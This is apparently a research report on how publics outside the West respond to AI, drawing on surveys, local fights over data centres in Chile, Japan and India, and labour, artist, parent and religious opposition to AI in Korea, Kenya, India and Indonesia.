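Part of the explanation is that people often use AI despite their doubts. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 63 percent of respondents agreed that "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway". Agreement ranged from 49 percent in the United States to 79 percent in China, and was 69 percent in South Korea, 67 percent in India, 61 percent in Brazil and 55 percent in both Japan and France. Ipsos suggests that people do this because they are afraid of missing out or becoming irrelevant, though it did not ask respondents for their reasons.

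The statement makes two claims at once, so disagreement is hard to interpret. An American who disagrees may trust AI completely or may not use it at all. Agreement is also hard to interpret. Ipsos asked about another statement, "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work", and 63 percent of Indians agreed. At least 30 percent of Indian respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements, which nearly contradict each other, as did at least 31 percent of Chinese respondents. Acquiescence bias probably explains many of these answers.

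The best evidence that approval and use go together among people with internet access comes from Ipsos, which asked people with jobs whether AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year. In Indonesia 85 percent said yes, as did 83 percent in India and 80 percent in Thailand, compared with 49 percent in the United States, 42 percent in France and 38 percent in Germany. If these answers are accurate, favourable attitudes may already be raising use among connected workers in Asia, though the effect does not show in national figures because so many other people are offline. Use could then grow quickly as access improves. But a tendency to agree with survey questions would produce the same ranking, and the surveys do not include enough information to tell which explanation is right.

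Even if many of the answers were careless, distrust seems to be a weak barrier to personal use, so a government or company cannot take widespread use as permission.

### Chatbots and deeper automation

These figures mostly cover people who open an AI website or app. A country could have a chatbot on every phone while its work was still organised much as it was in 2020. The economic effects of transformative AI would depend much more on whether firms and governments give it whole processes to run, such as insurance claims, warehouse operations or tax assessment.

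The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, the two countries with the most users, show some signs of this. IT Business Net's *The UAE’s AI Adoption Is a World Record* (2026), a press release, reports that a typical Emirati business that paid for an AI tool spent 268 dirhams (about $73) a month. That would buy subscriptions for a few employees but would not pay to automate a department. The figure is a weak guide to the whole economy because it may mainly describe small businesses and excludes businesses that use only free tools.

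In Singapore, a Microsoft survey found that 66 percent of AI users were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, compared with 58 percent worldwide. But only 24 percent thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy, slightly below the global average of 26 percent, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). Employees can evidently take up AI faster than their employers reorganise around it. The obstacle in such firms is management, and public attitudes to AI have little to do with it.

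How people use AI also varies with a country's income. Anthropic found that people in countries with less Claude use were more likely to use it to automate work, handing over a task instead of working through it with the model. They could be more willing to delegate, or it could equally be that the few Claude users in a poor country are unusual, for example because many of them write software for foreign clients. Anthropic (2026) also found that use for coursework was highest in the countries with the lowest GDP per head, and personal use highest in rich ones. Heavy use by students would be weak evidence of how soon a country's banks, for example, will automate.

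Public attitudes may affect these two kinds of adoption differently. Each person decides whether to use a chatbot, but a few managers or officials can automate a service for millions of people, including those who dislike AI or have never used it. If Thailand's largest banks let AI decide who gets a loan, most Thai borrowers would be subject to its decisions, even though only about one in eight working-age Thais uses generative AI today.

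## Local opposition to data centres in Asia, Latin America and Africa

People who dislike chatbots can avoid using them, but people who object to a data centre across the street have to stop it or change it, usually by suing, petitioning or protesting at public meetings. Disputes over data centres are therefore a good place to look for organised opposition in countries where people tell pollsters that they like AI.

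Most complaints follow from how data centres work. The computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove. Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water. Air cooling avoids this, but the fans are loud and blow hot air over the neighbourhood. Operators also keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and run them regularly to test them.

### Google's project in Cerrillos, Chile

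In February 2020 Google obtained an environmental permit for a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. It planned to pump 169 litres of groundwater a second, or about 14.6 million a day. *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026) notes that the aquifer supplies a large part of the population and is vulnerable to long droughts.

Residents and the municipality challenged the permit in an environmental court. *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (Roa Núñez, 2026) reports that Google then proposed to cool the building with air, and that the municipality and thirteen residents meanwhile dropped their claims. One resident kept hers, which was enough for the case to continue. In 2024 the court partly annulled the permit and blocked construction until Google redid the assessment to include the effects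 of climate change on the water supply. Google abandoned the original design that September.

The victory was short-lived, because in January 2026 the government of Gabriel Boric loosened Chile's rules on environmental assessment. Until then, a data centre had to enter the assessment system if it stored more than 80 tonnes of diesel or had a power line of more than 23 kilovolts. The government raised the fuel limit to 1,000 tonnes and exempted lines of up to 2 kilometres. In June, Google proposed an air-cooled data centre for the same site. According to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026), it would store 696 tonnes of diesel, nearly nine times the old limit but within the new one, and its power line would be 400 metres long. Its 44 generators could produce 120 megawatts, forty times the level at which a power station needs an assessment.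 On 16 October 2026, Chile's assessment service ruled that the project did not need one, because the generators would serve only as backup.

Mosacat, a local environmental movement, and the Latin American Observatory of Environmental Conflicts (OLCA) lead the opposition. They object that Google has avoided public participation for a project with the same owner, site and budget as the one the court stopped. In August they and several other organisations asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. They pointed out in their letter that data centres store fuel but don't produce it, and that the only fuel limits the government had raised were those on storage. In November Mosacat asked the regional government to pay for an independent study, according to El Ciudadano's *Community Organizations Raise Alarm Over Google Data Center in Cerrillos* (2026).

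The campaign helped delay the data centre by more than six years, and the new design uses no water for cooling. The ruling's role in that change is uncertain, since Google had already proposed air cooling while the lawsuit was under way. The project also faces less official scrutiny now than in 2020, and courts can't easily stop a government from relaxing the environmental rules they enforce against companies.

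Opposition has since spread to Puente Alto, also in greater Santiago, where a property company plans a data centre. CNN Chile's *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos* reports that the mayor, Matías Toledo, has demanded a full environmental study because he does not want a repeat of Cerrillos. Meanwhile, the national government has set up a permanent working group to speed up investment in data centres.

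### Hino and other places around Tokyo

Few people in Japan are hostile to AI, according to surveys of both internet users and the whole population, but residents around Tokyo are fighting data centres in at least half a dozen places. About 60 percent of the country's data centres are in or near the capital, according to AsiaOne's *Japan's data centre boom faces growing revolt from urban residents* (2026), and loose regulation allows developers to build them very close to homes.

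In Hino, on the outskirts of Tokyo, the developer Mitsui Fudosan plans to complete a three-building data centre on an 11-hectare site by February 2031. Two of the buildings were to be 72 metres tall. The city's environmental council (日野市環境審議会) counted sixteen complaints from residents about waste heat, thirteen about the developer's refusal to publish information, mainly on electricity use, carbon emissions and heat, and nine about noise. In a set of proposals, *データセンター事業への提案について*, the city asks Mitsui Fudosan to disclose such figures, carry out a voluntary environmental assessment and use effectively 100 percent renewable electricity, but the developer can decline these requests.

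Mitsui Fudosan has lowered the two tallest buildings to 63.5 metres, 12 percent below the height in the city's papers. (Japan Today's *Opposition to data centers grows in cramped urban Japan* puts the cut at a fifth, perhaps counting from an earlier plan.) The company also promises a strip of trees up to 78 metres wide. Yasuo Yamazaki, a campaigner who lives next to the site, worries most that its batteries could start a fire, and lowering the buildings does little to prevent that. Ground works began on 1 October 2026, in the month the developer had planned. *巨大ＤＣ着工に抗議* (2026), a report by the Tokyo branch of the Japanese Communist Party (日本共産党東京都委員会), describes residents protesting in a nearby park, where they could hear concrete being broken.

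In the Koto district of Tokyo, the Singaporean company Empyrion Digital plans to build a 51-metre data centre on a site 3.7 metres from an apartment block. It would store 1.2 million litres of heavy oil underground, in an area prone to floods and earthquakes. Residents have petitioned the metropolitan assembly for binding rules. In Kashiwa, where data centres are already operating, backup generators ran for about 110 hours in two months. The data centres' owner, the Hong Kong asset manager PAG, has put up sound barriers and shortened the hours of testing.

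Residents of Inzai, Japan, are suing the city and the firm that certified the plans for a 32-megawatt data centre, which the British company Colt is building 11 metres from one resident's apartment. They are suing because the city and the firm classified the data centre as an office. If it had been classified as a factory or warehouse, the law would have barred it from the site. Developers have used the office classification across Japan, so if the residents win, many other projects may become harder to build.

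Residents of Akishima, in western Tokyo, plan to sue a data centre developer for an injunction, in what would be the first case of its kind in Japan, according to *東京郊外に巨大データセンター、昭島市民が全国初の差し止め提訴へ* (京正, 2026). In Minoh, near Osaka, residents worried about low-frequency noise and lost sunlight have petitioned the city to examine a planned data centre, according to News On Japan's *Osaka Residents Voice Fears Over Massive Data Center*.

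Officials have mostly responded with advice. The Tokyo government's *まちと調和したデータセンターに向けたガイドライン* (東京都, 2026) supports the construction of data centres and encourages developers to talk to residents early. The national government aims to finish an action plan by the end of 2026, partly to head off disputes. *データセンター開発を問う②「住民軽視なら四大公害時代と変わらない」* (京正, 2026), an article in the business magazine Alterna, raises the prospect of a "new pollution" and invokes Japan's four great pollution cases of the 20th century, which include the mercury poisoning at Minamata. The victims won in court and the cases led to much stricter national laws, so the comparison is a serious one in Japan. But nobody in Hino or Inzai has suffered anything like mercury poisoning, and Japan may not pass similarly strict laws on data centres without a disaster on that scale.

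### Outcomes elsewhere

In Uruguay, protests during a drought led Google to redesign a data centre in 2023 to use less water, according to *Communities vs. Datacentres* (Firmin, 2026). *Mobilising against two existential threats* (Bello, 2026) reports that a Norwegian firm dropped its project in Oton, in the Philippines, after residents questioned its representative with open hostility at a public meeting. Bello doesn't name the firm or give the project's size. He is a Filipino activist who wants a mass movement against data centres, so he has a reason to celebrate a success.

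Google's $15 billion complex in Visakhapatnam, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, is much larger than any of these. Critics dispute how the authorities acquired the land. Tech Policy Press says that there was no public consultation, that the job figures were inflated and that Google has disclosed little about energy and water use. It also reports that the authorities quickly shut down critical journalism and citizens' petitions. Activists have marched against the complex, but the government has since granted it more land.

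African cases are harder to find, partly because the continent has few large data centres. In 2026 a South African housing movement and Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, lodged a planning objection to a very large data centre proposed for Cape Town. The South African government, by contrast, has changed its policy to treat data centres as infrastructure on a par with ports.

| Project | Outcome so far | Position in late 2026 |
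|---|---|---|
| Norwegian firm, Oton | Cancelled | Abandoned |
| Google, Cerrillos | Delayed and redesigned | Exempt from environmental assessment |
| Google, Uruguay | Redesigned | Going ahead with lower water use |
| Mitsui Fudosan, Hino | Slightly redesigned | Ground works under way |
| Colt, Inzai | Unaffected | Under construction, lawsuits pending |
| Empyrion, Koto | Unaffected | Completion planned for 2029, petitions pending |
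| Google, Visakhapatnam | Unaffected | More land granted |
| Cape Town | Undecided | Objection lodged |

Only one of the eight projects has been cancelled, and the evidence for that one is the weakest. The table probably makes opposition look more common than it is, because newspapers have little reason to report on a data centre that nobody opposes, and campaigners write about places where people are campaigning. Belaich counts 36 data centres operating in Chile and another 34 planned. If Cerrillos and Puente Alto were the only disputed ones, they would make up under 3 percent of the 70, but other disputes may well have reached only the local press.

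In countries where critics are afraid to speak, the bias is in the opposite direction. The cases are good evidence of what opposition can achieve in different political systems, but they can't show how often it occurs.

### Whether people object to AI or to the building

Residents in these disputes mostly complain about water, heat, noise, fuel and lost sunlight, and rarely mention AI itself. Even *Draining water and straining grids*, Rebbani's Greenpeace article about resistance to AI data centres around the world, lists the grievances as water use, electricity costs, pollution and land.

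Opponents of a data centre may have objections they don't state. A planning office will consider a complaint that the building will block a flat's sunlight, but probably not that AI will put the resident's son out of work, so a sensible opponent of AI would complain about the sunlight. In Cerrillos, air cooling removed the original objection about groundwater, and the campaign continued over noise, heat and the risk of diesel contamination. These are real drawbacks of the new design, so the campaigners may have been responding to it, or they may have opposed the data centre whatever its design. OLCA's director, Lucio Cuenca, argues that many of Chile's data centres are unnecessary for the country because they mostly serve global commerce and finance, an objection that a different cooling system would not address.

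The reason for an objection affects what a company can do about it. If residents are worried about water, the company can change the cooling, and if noise keeps them awake, it can build a sound barrier or choose another site. These changes take time and money, but the computing capacity still gets built. People who object to AI itself have little reason to settle for such changes. Moving the data centre would not satisfy them, and they might go on to oppose AI in schools or hospitals. Opposition based on water and noise is therefore less of a threat to AI, even when it is just as fierce.

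Cancelling a data centre causes the same loss of computing whatever the reason. So far that loss appears small outside the West. Google's announced investment in Visakhapatnam, India, is 75 times its investment in Cerrillos, Chile, and the Visakhapatnam complex is going ahead. Firmin reports that by 2025 public pressure had changed, delayed or cancelled projects worth more than $77 billion in the United States and $42 billion in Europe, but gives no totals for other regions. Investors can also take their projects elsewhere, and Desde Abajo's *El mundo rechaza la construcción masiva de data centers* (2026) reports that opposition in the United States and Europe is one reason they are looking to Latin America.

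Operators want some data centres close to cities because services such as financial trading and games need very fast responses. Training an AI model does not, so a company can do it hundreds of kilometres from the nearest user. If Japan banned data centres from residential areas, some online services in Tokyo might become slower or more expensive, but the ban would hardly affect the development of more capable models.

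### The protests planned for January 2027

Some activists want to turn these local disputes into a movement against AI. A coalition called Down With Data Centers is organising protests around the world on 23 and 24 January 2027. Its members include tech workers and people from unions and social movements. They object to the data centres' water and energy use and to AI itself, which they associate with the loss of millions of jobs, permanent surveillance, automated weapons and disinformation.

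In mid-November the organisers counted nineteen countries on four continents in the coalition. At least one must be in Asia, Africa or South America, since Europe, North America and Oceania account for only three continents. Desde Abajo reported that more than a hundred groups in 15 European countries had already demonstrated for a pause on AI data centres on 6 and 7 November. The coalition could therefore reach nineteen countries with very few from outside Europe.

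Campaigners outside the West already learn from each other. Belaich writes that the court victory in Cerrillos became an example for communities in other countries. In *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests*, Rüsberg interviewed a Mosacat member for the Indian magazine Down To Earth, which presented Cerrillos as a warning to India. Bello argues that data centres are ideal targets because people can mobilise against them where they live, which they can't do with a climate summit.

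It is unclear whether residents who oppose local data centres will want to join protests against AI in January. Someone in Kashiwa who hates the smell of diesel may have no objection to AI, and joining a campaign against "Big Tech" could make the officials he is trying to persuade less sympathetic. If large crowds in Santiago or Visakhapatnam do protest against AI itself, that would be new, and it would be much stronger evidence than another petition about noise against the assumption that resistance to AI is low outside the United States and Europe.

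### Why a country can approve while a neighbourhood refuses

National opinion is a poor predictor of these disputes. The marches in Visakhapatnam took place even though India is one of only three countries in the 2026 Ipsos survey, all Asian, where at least two in three people agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its harm to the environment.

The Ipsos result is compatible with local opposition because the question concerns AI in general and the environment in general. Suppose a data centre is worth $5 a year to each of ten million users, and costs each of its 2,000 neighbours $5,000 a year in noise, fumes and lost property value. The benefits come to $50 million a year and the harm to $10 million. Everyone, including the neighbours, could truthfully tell a pollster that the benefits outweigh the harm. But each neighbour who is also a user loses $4,995 a year and has good reason to go to court,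 while the other users have too little at stake to spend even an evening defending the data centre.

In this example, the operator could compensate the neighbours in full if it could collect a fifth of what the users gain. Local refusal would then make AI more expensive without stopping it. In practice, compensation is difficult when the harm is a small chance of a fuel fire, or when a farmer needs the water more than the money. The benefits may also go to people in other countries, as Cuenca complains. A Chilean can believe that AI is worth the environmental harm and still ask why Santiago should bear that harm for users abroad.

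No Asian survey seems to have asked whether people would accept a data centre near their own home, which is the more relevant question. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) reports that when Gallup asked Americans, 71 percent were opposed. That figure can't be applied to India or Thailand, because Americans view AI less favourably than people there do.

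National attitudes to AI may still affect how much opposition data centres face. People in Japan and Chile, which have some of the best-documented disputes, are much less excited about AI than people in India or Thailand. But both countries are also democracies whose courts accept cases against data centres, and land is scarce in Tokyo and water in Santiago. These conditions could also explain the opposition, and two countries are too few to separate their effects from those of national attitudes.

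Public approval of AI may matter more after a protest has started. A government that relaxes its rules for data centres annoys the people who live beside them, but it risks little if other voters like AI or don't care. Chile's government could rewrite its rules despite the ruling on Cerrillos, and India's could grant more land despite the marches. If data centres began to raise electricity bills for everyone, as campaigners in the United States say they do, opposition would spread beyond a few neighbourhoods and overruling it would be much riskier.

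## Opposition by workers, artists, parents and religious authorities

Workers can put pressure on a company by stopping production, which people who live beside a data centre cannot do. In the summer of 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, repeatedly stopped production in a dispute partly about humanoid robots.

### Hyundai's humanoid robots

Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the humanoid robot Atlas. Early in 2026 Hyundai announced that it would gradually introduce Atlas on its main production lines in South Korea and abroad, starting at a plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028. Hyundai's union responded on 22 January that "not a single robot can be deployed at worksites without an agreement" (The Korea Times, 2026).

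That would have amounted to a veto. The union made milder demands in the annual wage talks. It wanted assurances that no one would lose their job or face worse working conditions because of new technology (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). It also wanted bonuses equal to 30 percent of the previous year's net profit. In June more than 86 percent of its roughly 40,000 members voted for a strike.

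Hyundai Motor workers began partial strikes in mid-July. Robots were one of several demands, so Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, is only partly right to present the strikes as the first anywhere to halt a car plant over humanoid robots. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) lists pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the points of conflict, but not robots. Nobody knows whether the members would have struck over robots alone.

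Hyundai Motor's union members had been on strike for 60 hours by 21 August, when they held their first full-day walkout in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry estimates of 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hyundai put the loss at more than 1 trillion won.

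The deal that ended the strikes raised monthly pay by 100,000 won ($72) and included a bonus of 400 percent of base pay plus 12.7 million won. On AI, the two sides agreed only to discuss employment when Hyundai introduces new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). Hyundai also promised to share information about new projects. It said the union agreed that AI and robotics were essential to the company's survival. The deal was accepted by 61.55 percent of the members who voted.

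Hyundai will also hire 500 technical workers by the end of 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) reports that the deal has been interpreted, because of this hiring, as a trade between the speed of automation and job security. The hiring gives some reassurance, though 500 people are little more than 1 percent of the union's membership. But none of the reported terms limits the number of robots or how soon they arrive.

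Kia, Hyundai's sister company, reached its own deal on the same day without a strike. 홍 (2026) reports in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의* that Kia and its union agreed to respond jointly to changes in the industry and to try to turn greater competitiveness into secure jobs. That is about as vague as what Hyundai's workers got on AI after 60 hours of strikes. The strikes may have won Hyundai's workers money, but there is little sign that they won much protection from robots.

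Hyundai could also have partly avoided a stricter agreement, because the first robots are going to the US state of Georgia, where a Korean union has no say. If the union had kept Atlas out of South Korea, the company could have installed more of the robots in the United States. Adoption would then have shifted from Asia to America, the opposite of the shift expected by people who think Western restraint only moves AI elsewhere.

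The union may also win fixed monthly salaries for production workers. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*, reports that the company and the union are considering them. Such salaries would protect the income of workers who now rely on overtime if robots took over the night shift, and would make the robots easier to accept.

### Samsung: a dispute about sharing the profits of AI

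A few months before the Hyundai strikes, a larger strike had seemed likely at Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips. The workers wanted more of the money that Samsung was making from AI, though they were not trying to stop or slow the technology. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* still presented the dispute as a glimpse of how a backlash against AI could play out.

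AI data centres need large numbers of memory chips, and Samsung's operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 was about 750 percent higher than a year earlier. Samsung's union demanded that the company remove its cap on bonuses and pay out 15 percent of its operating profit, according to The Edge Singapore. One grievance was that the rival chipmaker SK hynix had paid bonuses more than three times as large the year before. The union planned to strike for 18 days from 21 May. Associated Press' *Samsung's union puts off strike after reaching last-minute wage deal with management* reports that the union suspended the strike plan on 20 May, after the government mediated.

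Samsung's agreement with its union gives chip workers a special bonus worth 10.5 percent of the business's performance earnings, with no cap (Human Resources Online, *Samsung Electronics union calls off planned 18-day strike*, 2026). Sobhan's *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (2026) puts the bonus at roughly $370,000 each this year for about 78,000 people. Nearly 74 percent of the 62,616 workers who voted approved the deal (Malay Mail, *Samsung workers approve AI-era pay deal and pull back from strike brink*, 2026).

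Colleagues who make televisions and phones, and who would get much less, objected afterwards. A smaller union that represents them asked a court to block the vote. Fan (2026), in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*, reports that the main union then lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority of the workforce. The dispute at SK hynix was also about how to divide the gains. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*, reports that production workers there rejected an offer to pay 60 percent of their bonuses in shares, and that in September 57 percent of voters accepted half in shares and half in cash.

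A long strike at Samsung would still have slowed AI, since data centres cannot run without memory. A labour dispute can therefore threaten the supply of AI even if everyone involved hopes AI will flourish. The settlement makes such a dispute less likely, because tens of thousands of well-organised Koreans now earn more when the world builds more data centres. The Samsung dispute should not be counted as cultural resistance, and the settlement may well have given these workers a reason to oppose restrictions on AI.

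### Kenyan moderators and data workers

Workers in Nairobi do some of the least pleasant jobs that AI and social media depend on. Data labellers tag photographs and write or grade chatbot answers so that companies can train AI models on them. Content moderators look at violent or sexual posts and decide whether to remove them. Newsday reported that some moderators told the Associated Press they had watched horrific material eight hours a day for $414 a month.

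Nothias (2026) gives a history of lawsuits by Facebook moderators in Nairobi. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated posts for the outsourcing company Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi moderation hub that Sama ran, eliminating more than 200 jobs. In March, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal, claiming that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them. In May, more than 150 workers founded a moderators' union.

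Meta mainly argued that it had no business in Kenya and did not employ the moderators, but Kenyan judges have rejected this defence several times. One judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's own software. In September 2024, after mediation had failed, the Court of Appeal let the cases continue. In April 2026 a court ordered officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify in a case that now has 187 petitioners (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). None of these rulings settles whether the moderators' allegations are true. Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

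The right to sue Meta in Kenya is a substantial victory, since many technology companies use contractors abroad and would prefer to answer only to courts at home. But companies can move the work elsewhere. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended another contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The labour rights group Equidem, in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, accuses Meta of leaving to avoid accountability. The timing is consistent with that accusation but doesn't prove it, because companies also drop contractors for ordinary commercial reasons.

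Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs, and *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that it has in effect taken Meta's side. According to *Kenya* (Nderi, 2025), tech workers have challenged in court a business bill they see as the result of lobbying after the moderators' lawsuits. So even if the moderators win in court, they could still lose if parliament changes the law, as the opponents of Google's data centre in Chile found.

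Data labellers are in a weaker position. Ten of them formed a collective at the end of 2023 and hoped to make it a trade union, but this proved difficult, so in early 2025 they founded the Data Labelers Association instead. Most members keep their membership secret because they fear the platforms that give them work, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. The association had 1,100 members by the time WageIndicator published *Life After Meta*. According to AFP (2025), it wants a code of conduct with written contracts, fair pay, breaks, freedom of association and psychological support for people who see harmful content. In June 2026 it and other Kenyan groups called for an international convention on platform work, according to The Standard (2026).

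No one in these groups is asking AI companies to stop building AI. If the companies did stop, labellers whose only experience is tagging photos and testing chatbots would be among the first to suffer. Meeting the groups' demands would make training models somewhat more expensive, but probably not by enough to matter to companies that spend billions on chips.

Another Kenyan lawsuit does attack Facebook's algorithms, which the plaintiffs say spread hatred during the war in Tigray. The plaintiffs are a former Amnesty International researcher, a Kenyan human rights group and the son of an Ethiopian professor whom gunmen killed in 2021 after Facebook posts accused him of links with rebels. They are suing Meta to make it demote hateful posts, hire enough competent moderators and compensate victims.

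### Artists and consent

Artists are more likely than Kenyan labellers to want some AI products withdrawn, because a model that copies their style or voice competes with them directly. In August 2022 the Japanese company Radius5 launched Mimic, an app that could learn an illustrator's style from a few dozen pictures. Illustrators feared that strangers would upload their work, and their complaints led the company to suspend the app after a day. It came back in November with checks meant to ensure that users had drawn the pictures they uploaded.

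Japanese voice actors asked for something similar in October 2024, when 26 of them started a campaign called "No More Unauthorised Generative AI". Voice actors can oppose unauthorised cloning and still be happy to license their voices for other uses. In the same month, Aoni Production, a large agency for voice actors, agreed to let the company CoeFont make AI versions of ten actors' voices for products like voice assistants, but not for acting.

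The Japanese had little legal protection, since copyright law there lets developers train models on published works without permission in most cases. Mexican voice actors demonstrated in Mexico City in July 2025 after the national electoral institute used an AI copy of the voice of Pepe Lavat, a well-known dubbing actor who died in 2018. They wanted the law changed to treat a voice as biometric data, like a fingerprint, so that nobody could clone it without consent. In Brazil, a movement of dubbing artists called Dublagem Viva ("living dubbing") goes further and wants only humans to do dubbing, which would keep AI out of a whole line of work. The campaigners also defend Brazilian dubbing as part of the country's culture, so their demand is closer to cultural resistance than a request for royalties is.

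In India, an artist's ability to resist AI depends heavily on fame and ownership. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order against companies that offered AI imitations of his voice. A year later the film company Eros re-released the romance *Raanjhanaa* with a happy ending made with AI, over the public objections of its director, Aanand L. Rai, and its star, Dhanush. Singh could rely on rights in his famous voice, but Eros owned the film. A dubbing actor may have neither fame nor ownership, and a union contract or a new law would help such an actor more than the precedent from Singh's case.

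### South Korea's AI textbooks

The largest reversal among these cases happened in South Korean schools. In 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol's government announced digital textbooks that would use AI to adapt lessons to each pupil. It planned to introduce them in March 2025 for mathematics, English and computing, in some years of primary school and the first years of middle and high school.

Many parents worried that their children already spent too long on screens. In mid-2024 more than 50,000 people petitioned the National Assembly for a postponement, enough to require a committee to consider the request. Teachers' unions complained that the ministry was rushing, that teachers had too little training and that the benefits were unproven. Pupils' data was also a concern.

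In December 2024 South Korea's opposition parties, which had a majority in the assembly, passed a bill to reclassify the textbooks as "educational materials". Schools must use official textbooks but can choose whether to use educational materials. The acting president vetoed the bill in January 2025, but the ministry had already agreed to let each school decide for the first year. About a third of schools adopted the textbooks, including nearly all schools in the conservative city of Daegu but fewer than one in ten in Sejong.

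Yoon had meanwhile lost office after his attempt to impose martial law, and Lee Jae-myung, who had promised to make the textbooks optional, won the presidential election in June. On 4 August 2025, after the textbooks had been in classrooms for a single term, the assembly again voted to take away their status as textbooks. The number of schools using them fell from roughly 4,100 to 2,100 the next term. Publishers had invested heavily because they expected a guaranteed market, and some went to court.

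Parents and teachers account for only part of this. Without the martial law crisis, Yoon's party might have held the presidency until 2027 and vetoed every attempt at reclassification. Lee's party also had a partisan reason to undo a rival's flagship policy. But the petition and the unions' complaints came before the crisis and gave the opposition a popular cause. The resistance also went well beyond parliament, since few schools in most regions wanted the product even while it was free to them and officially a textbook.

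Few South Koreans are hostile to AI in general, but many parents objected to the state requiring their eight-year-olds to learn mathematics from it. The National Assembly did not ban the software, and schools can still buy it.

### Face recognition in Indian public services

In India, disputes over face recognition have often involved the public employees whom the state expects to operate it. From July 2025, the national government required workers at village childcare centres (anganwadis) to match a mother's face with her official record before giving her a take-home ration. The workers' unions protested that the app failed on cheap phones and weak networks, and left workers to turn hungry families away. The government still introduced the system on schedule.

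The best example of staff successfully refusing an attendance system comes from schools in India. In July 2024 the state of Uttar Pradesh told primary school teachers to record their attendance with face recognition on school tablets. Most of them didn't, citing flooded roads and bad connections, and some wore black armbands to work. After about a week the state suspended the order for two months and promised a committee.

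The teachers had more power over the system than the anganwadi workers did. If hundreds of thousands of teachers ignore an attendance app, the state has no attendance data and can hardly dismiss them all. An anganwadi worker who ignores the ration app has to withhold food from a neighbour or risk trouble for handing it out unrecorded. She is also poorly paid and doesn't have a teacher's job security.

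Neither group objected to AI itself. Better phones would have resolved many of the childcare workers' complaints. But the teachers also resented being treated as suspected truants, and a more accurate camera would have made that resentment worse.

### Islamic rulings on guidance from AI

Religious authorities can tell believers not to use AI for certain purposes even where the state permits it. In September 2023, scholars at a national conference of Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Islamic organisation, with tens of millions of followers, ruled that Muslims may not ask AI for religious guidance in order to follow it, because nobody can guarantee that the answer is correct.

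The ruling limits only one use of AI. A Muslim farmer who follows it can ask a chatbot about crop disease but should take a question about inheritance to a scholar. Egypt's official body for religious rulings, Dar al-Ifta, took a comparable position at an international conference it held on AI in August 2025, saying that AI can help a qualified scholar but cannot replace one.

Such rulings may reflect scholars' professional interest in remaining the people whom others consult, as doctors' warnings against online diagnosis may. They may also reflect concern about accuracy. Chatbots do invent quotations, and an invented saying of the Prophet is a serious matter in a tradition where a ruling depends on exact sources and on the training of the person who gives it. More reliable models could soften the rulings if accuracy is the main concern, but not if the guidance must come from a responsible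 human being.

Nahdlatul Ulama cannot enforce its ruling, and nobody seems to have measured whether Indonesians obey it. Some may well ask a chatbot in private anyway.

### Who won what

| Group | Means of pressure | Result | What happened to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai workers | Union, 60 hours of strikes | Pay, 500 hires, talks about jobs | Robots still planned from 2028 |
| Samsung chip workers | Union, threat of a strike | Very large bonuses | They did not oppose it |
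| Kenyan moderators | Courts, new union | Right to sue Meta in Kenya | No restriction |
| Kenyan data labellers | Association without union status | No binding code yet | No restriction |
| Japanese illustrators | Public complaints | Two-month suspension of Mimic | Returned with checks on users |
| Arijit Singh | Court | Interim order | Named companies had to stop cloning his voice |
| Korean parents and teachers | Petition, unions, parliament | Loss of textbook status | Optional, with use down by half |
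| Uttar Pradesh teachers | Mass refusal | Two-month suspension | Delayed |
| Anganwadi workers | Union protests | No exemption | Introduced on schedule |

The two Korean manufacturing unions had more power than any other group in the table, but they won mostly money, and less powerful groups won stronger restrictions on AI. Competition probably explains part of this. Hyundai's managers worry that Chinese carmakers will automate even if Hyundai does not, and its workers know that their bonuses depend on selling cars. Primary schools do not compete with foreign schools for pupils, so they can give up an AI textbook without losing any to them. Opponents therefore seem to have a better chance of removing AI from public services, where a government can easily reverse its decision, than from export industries.

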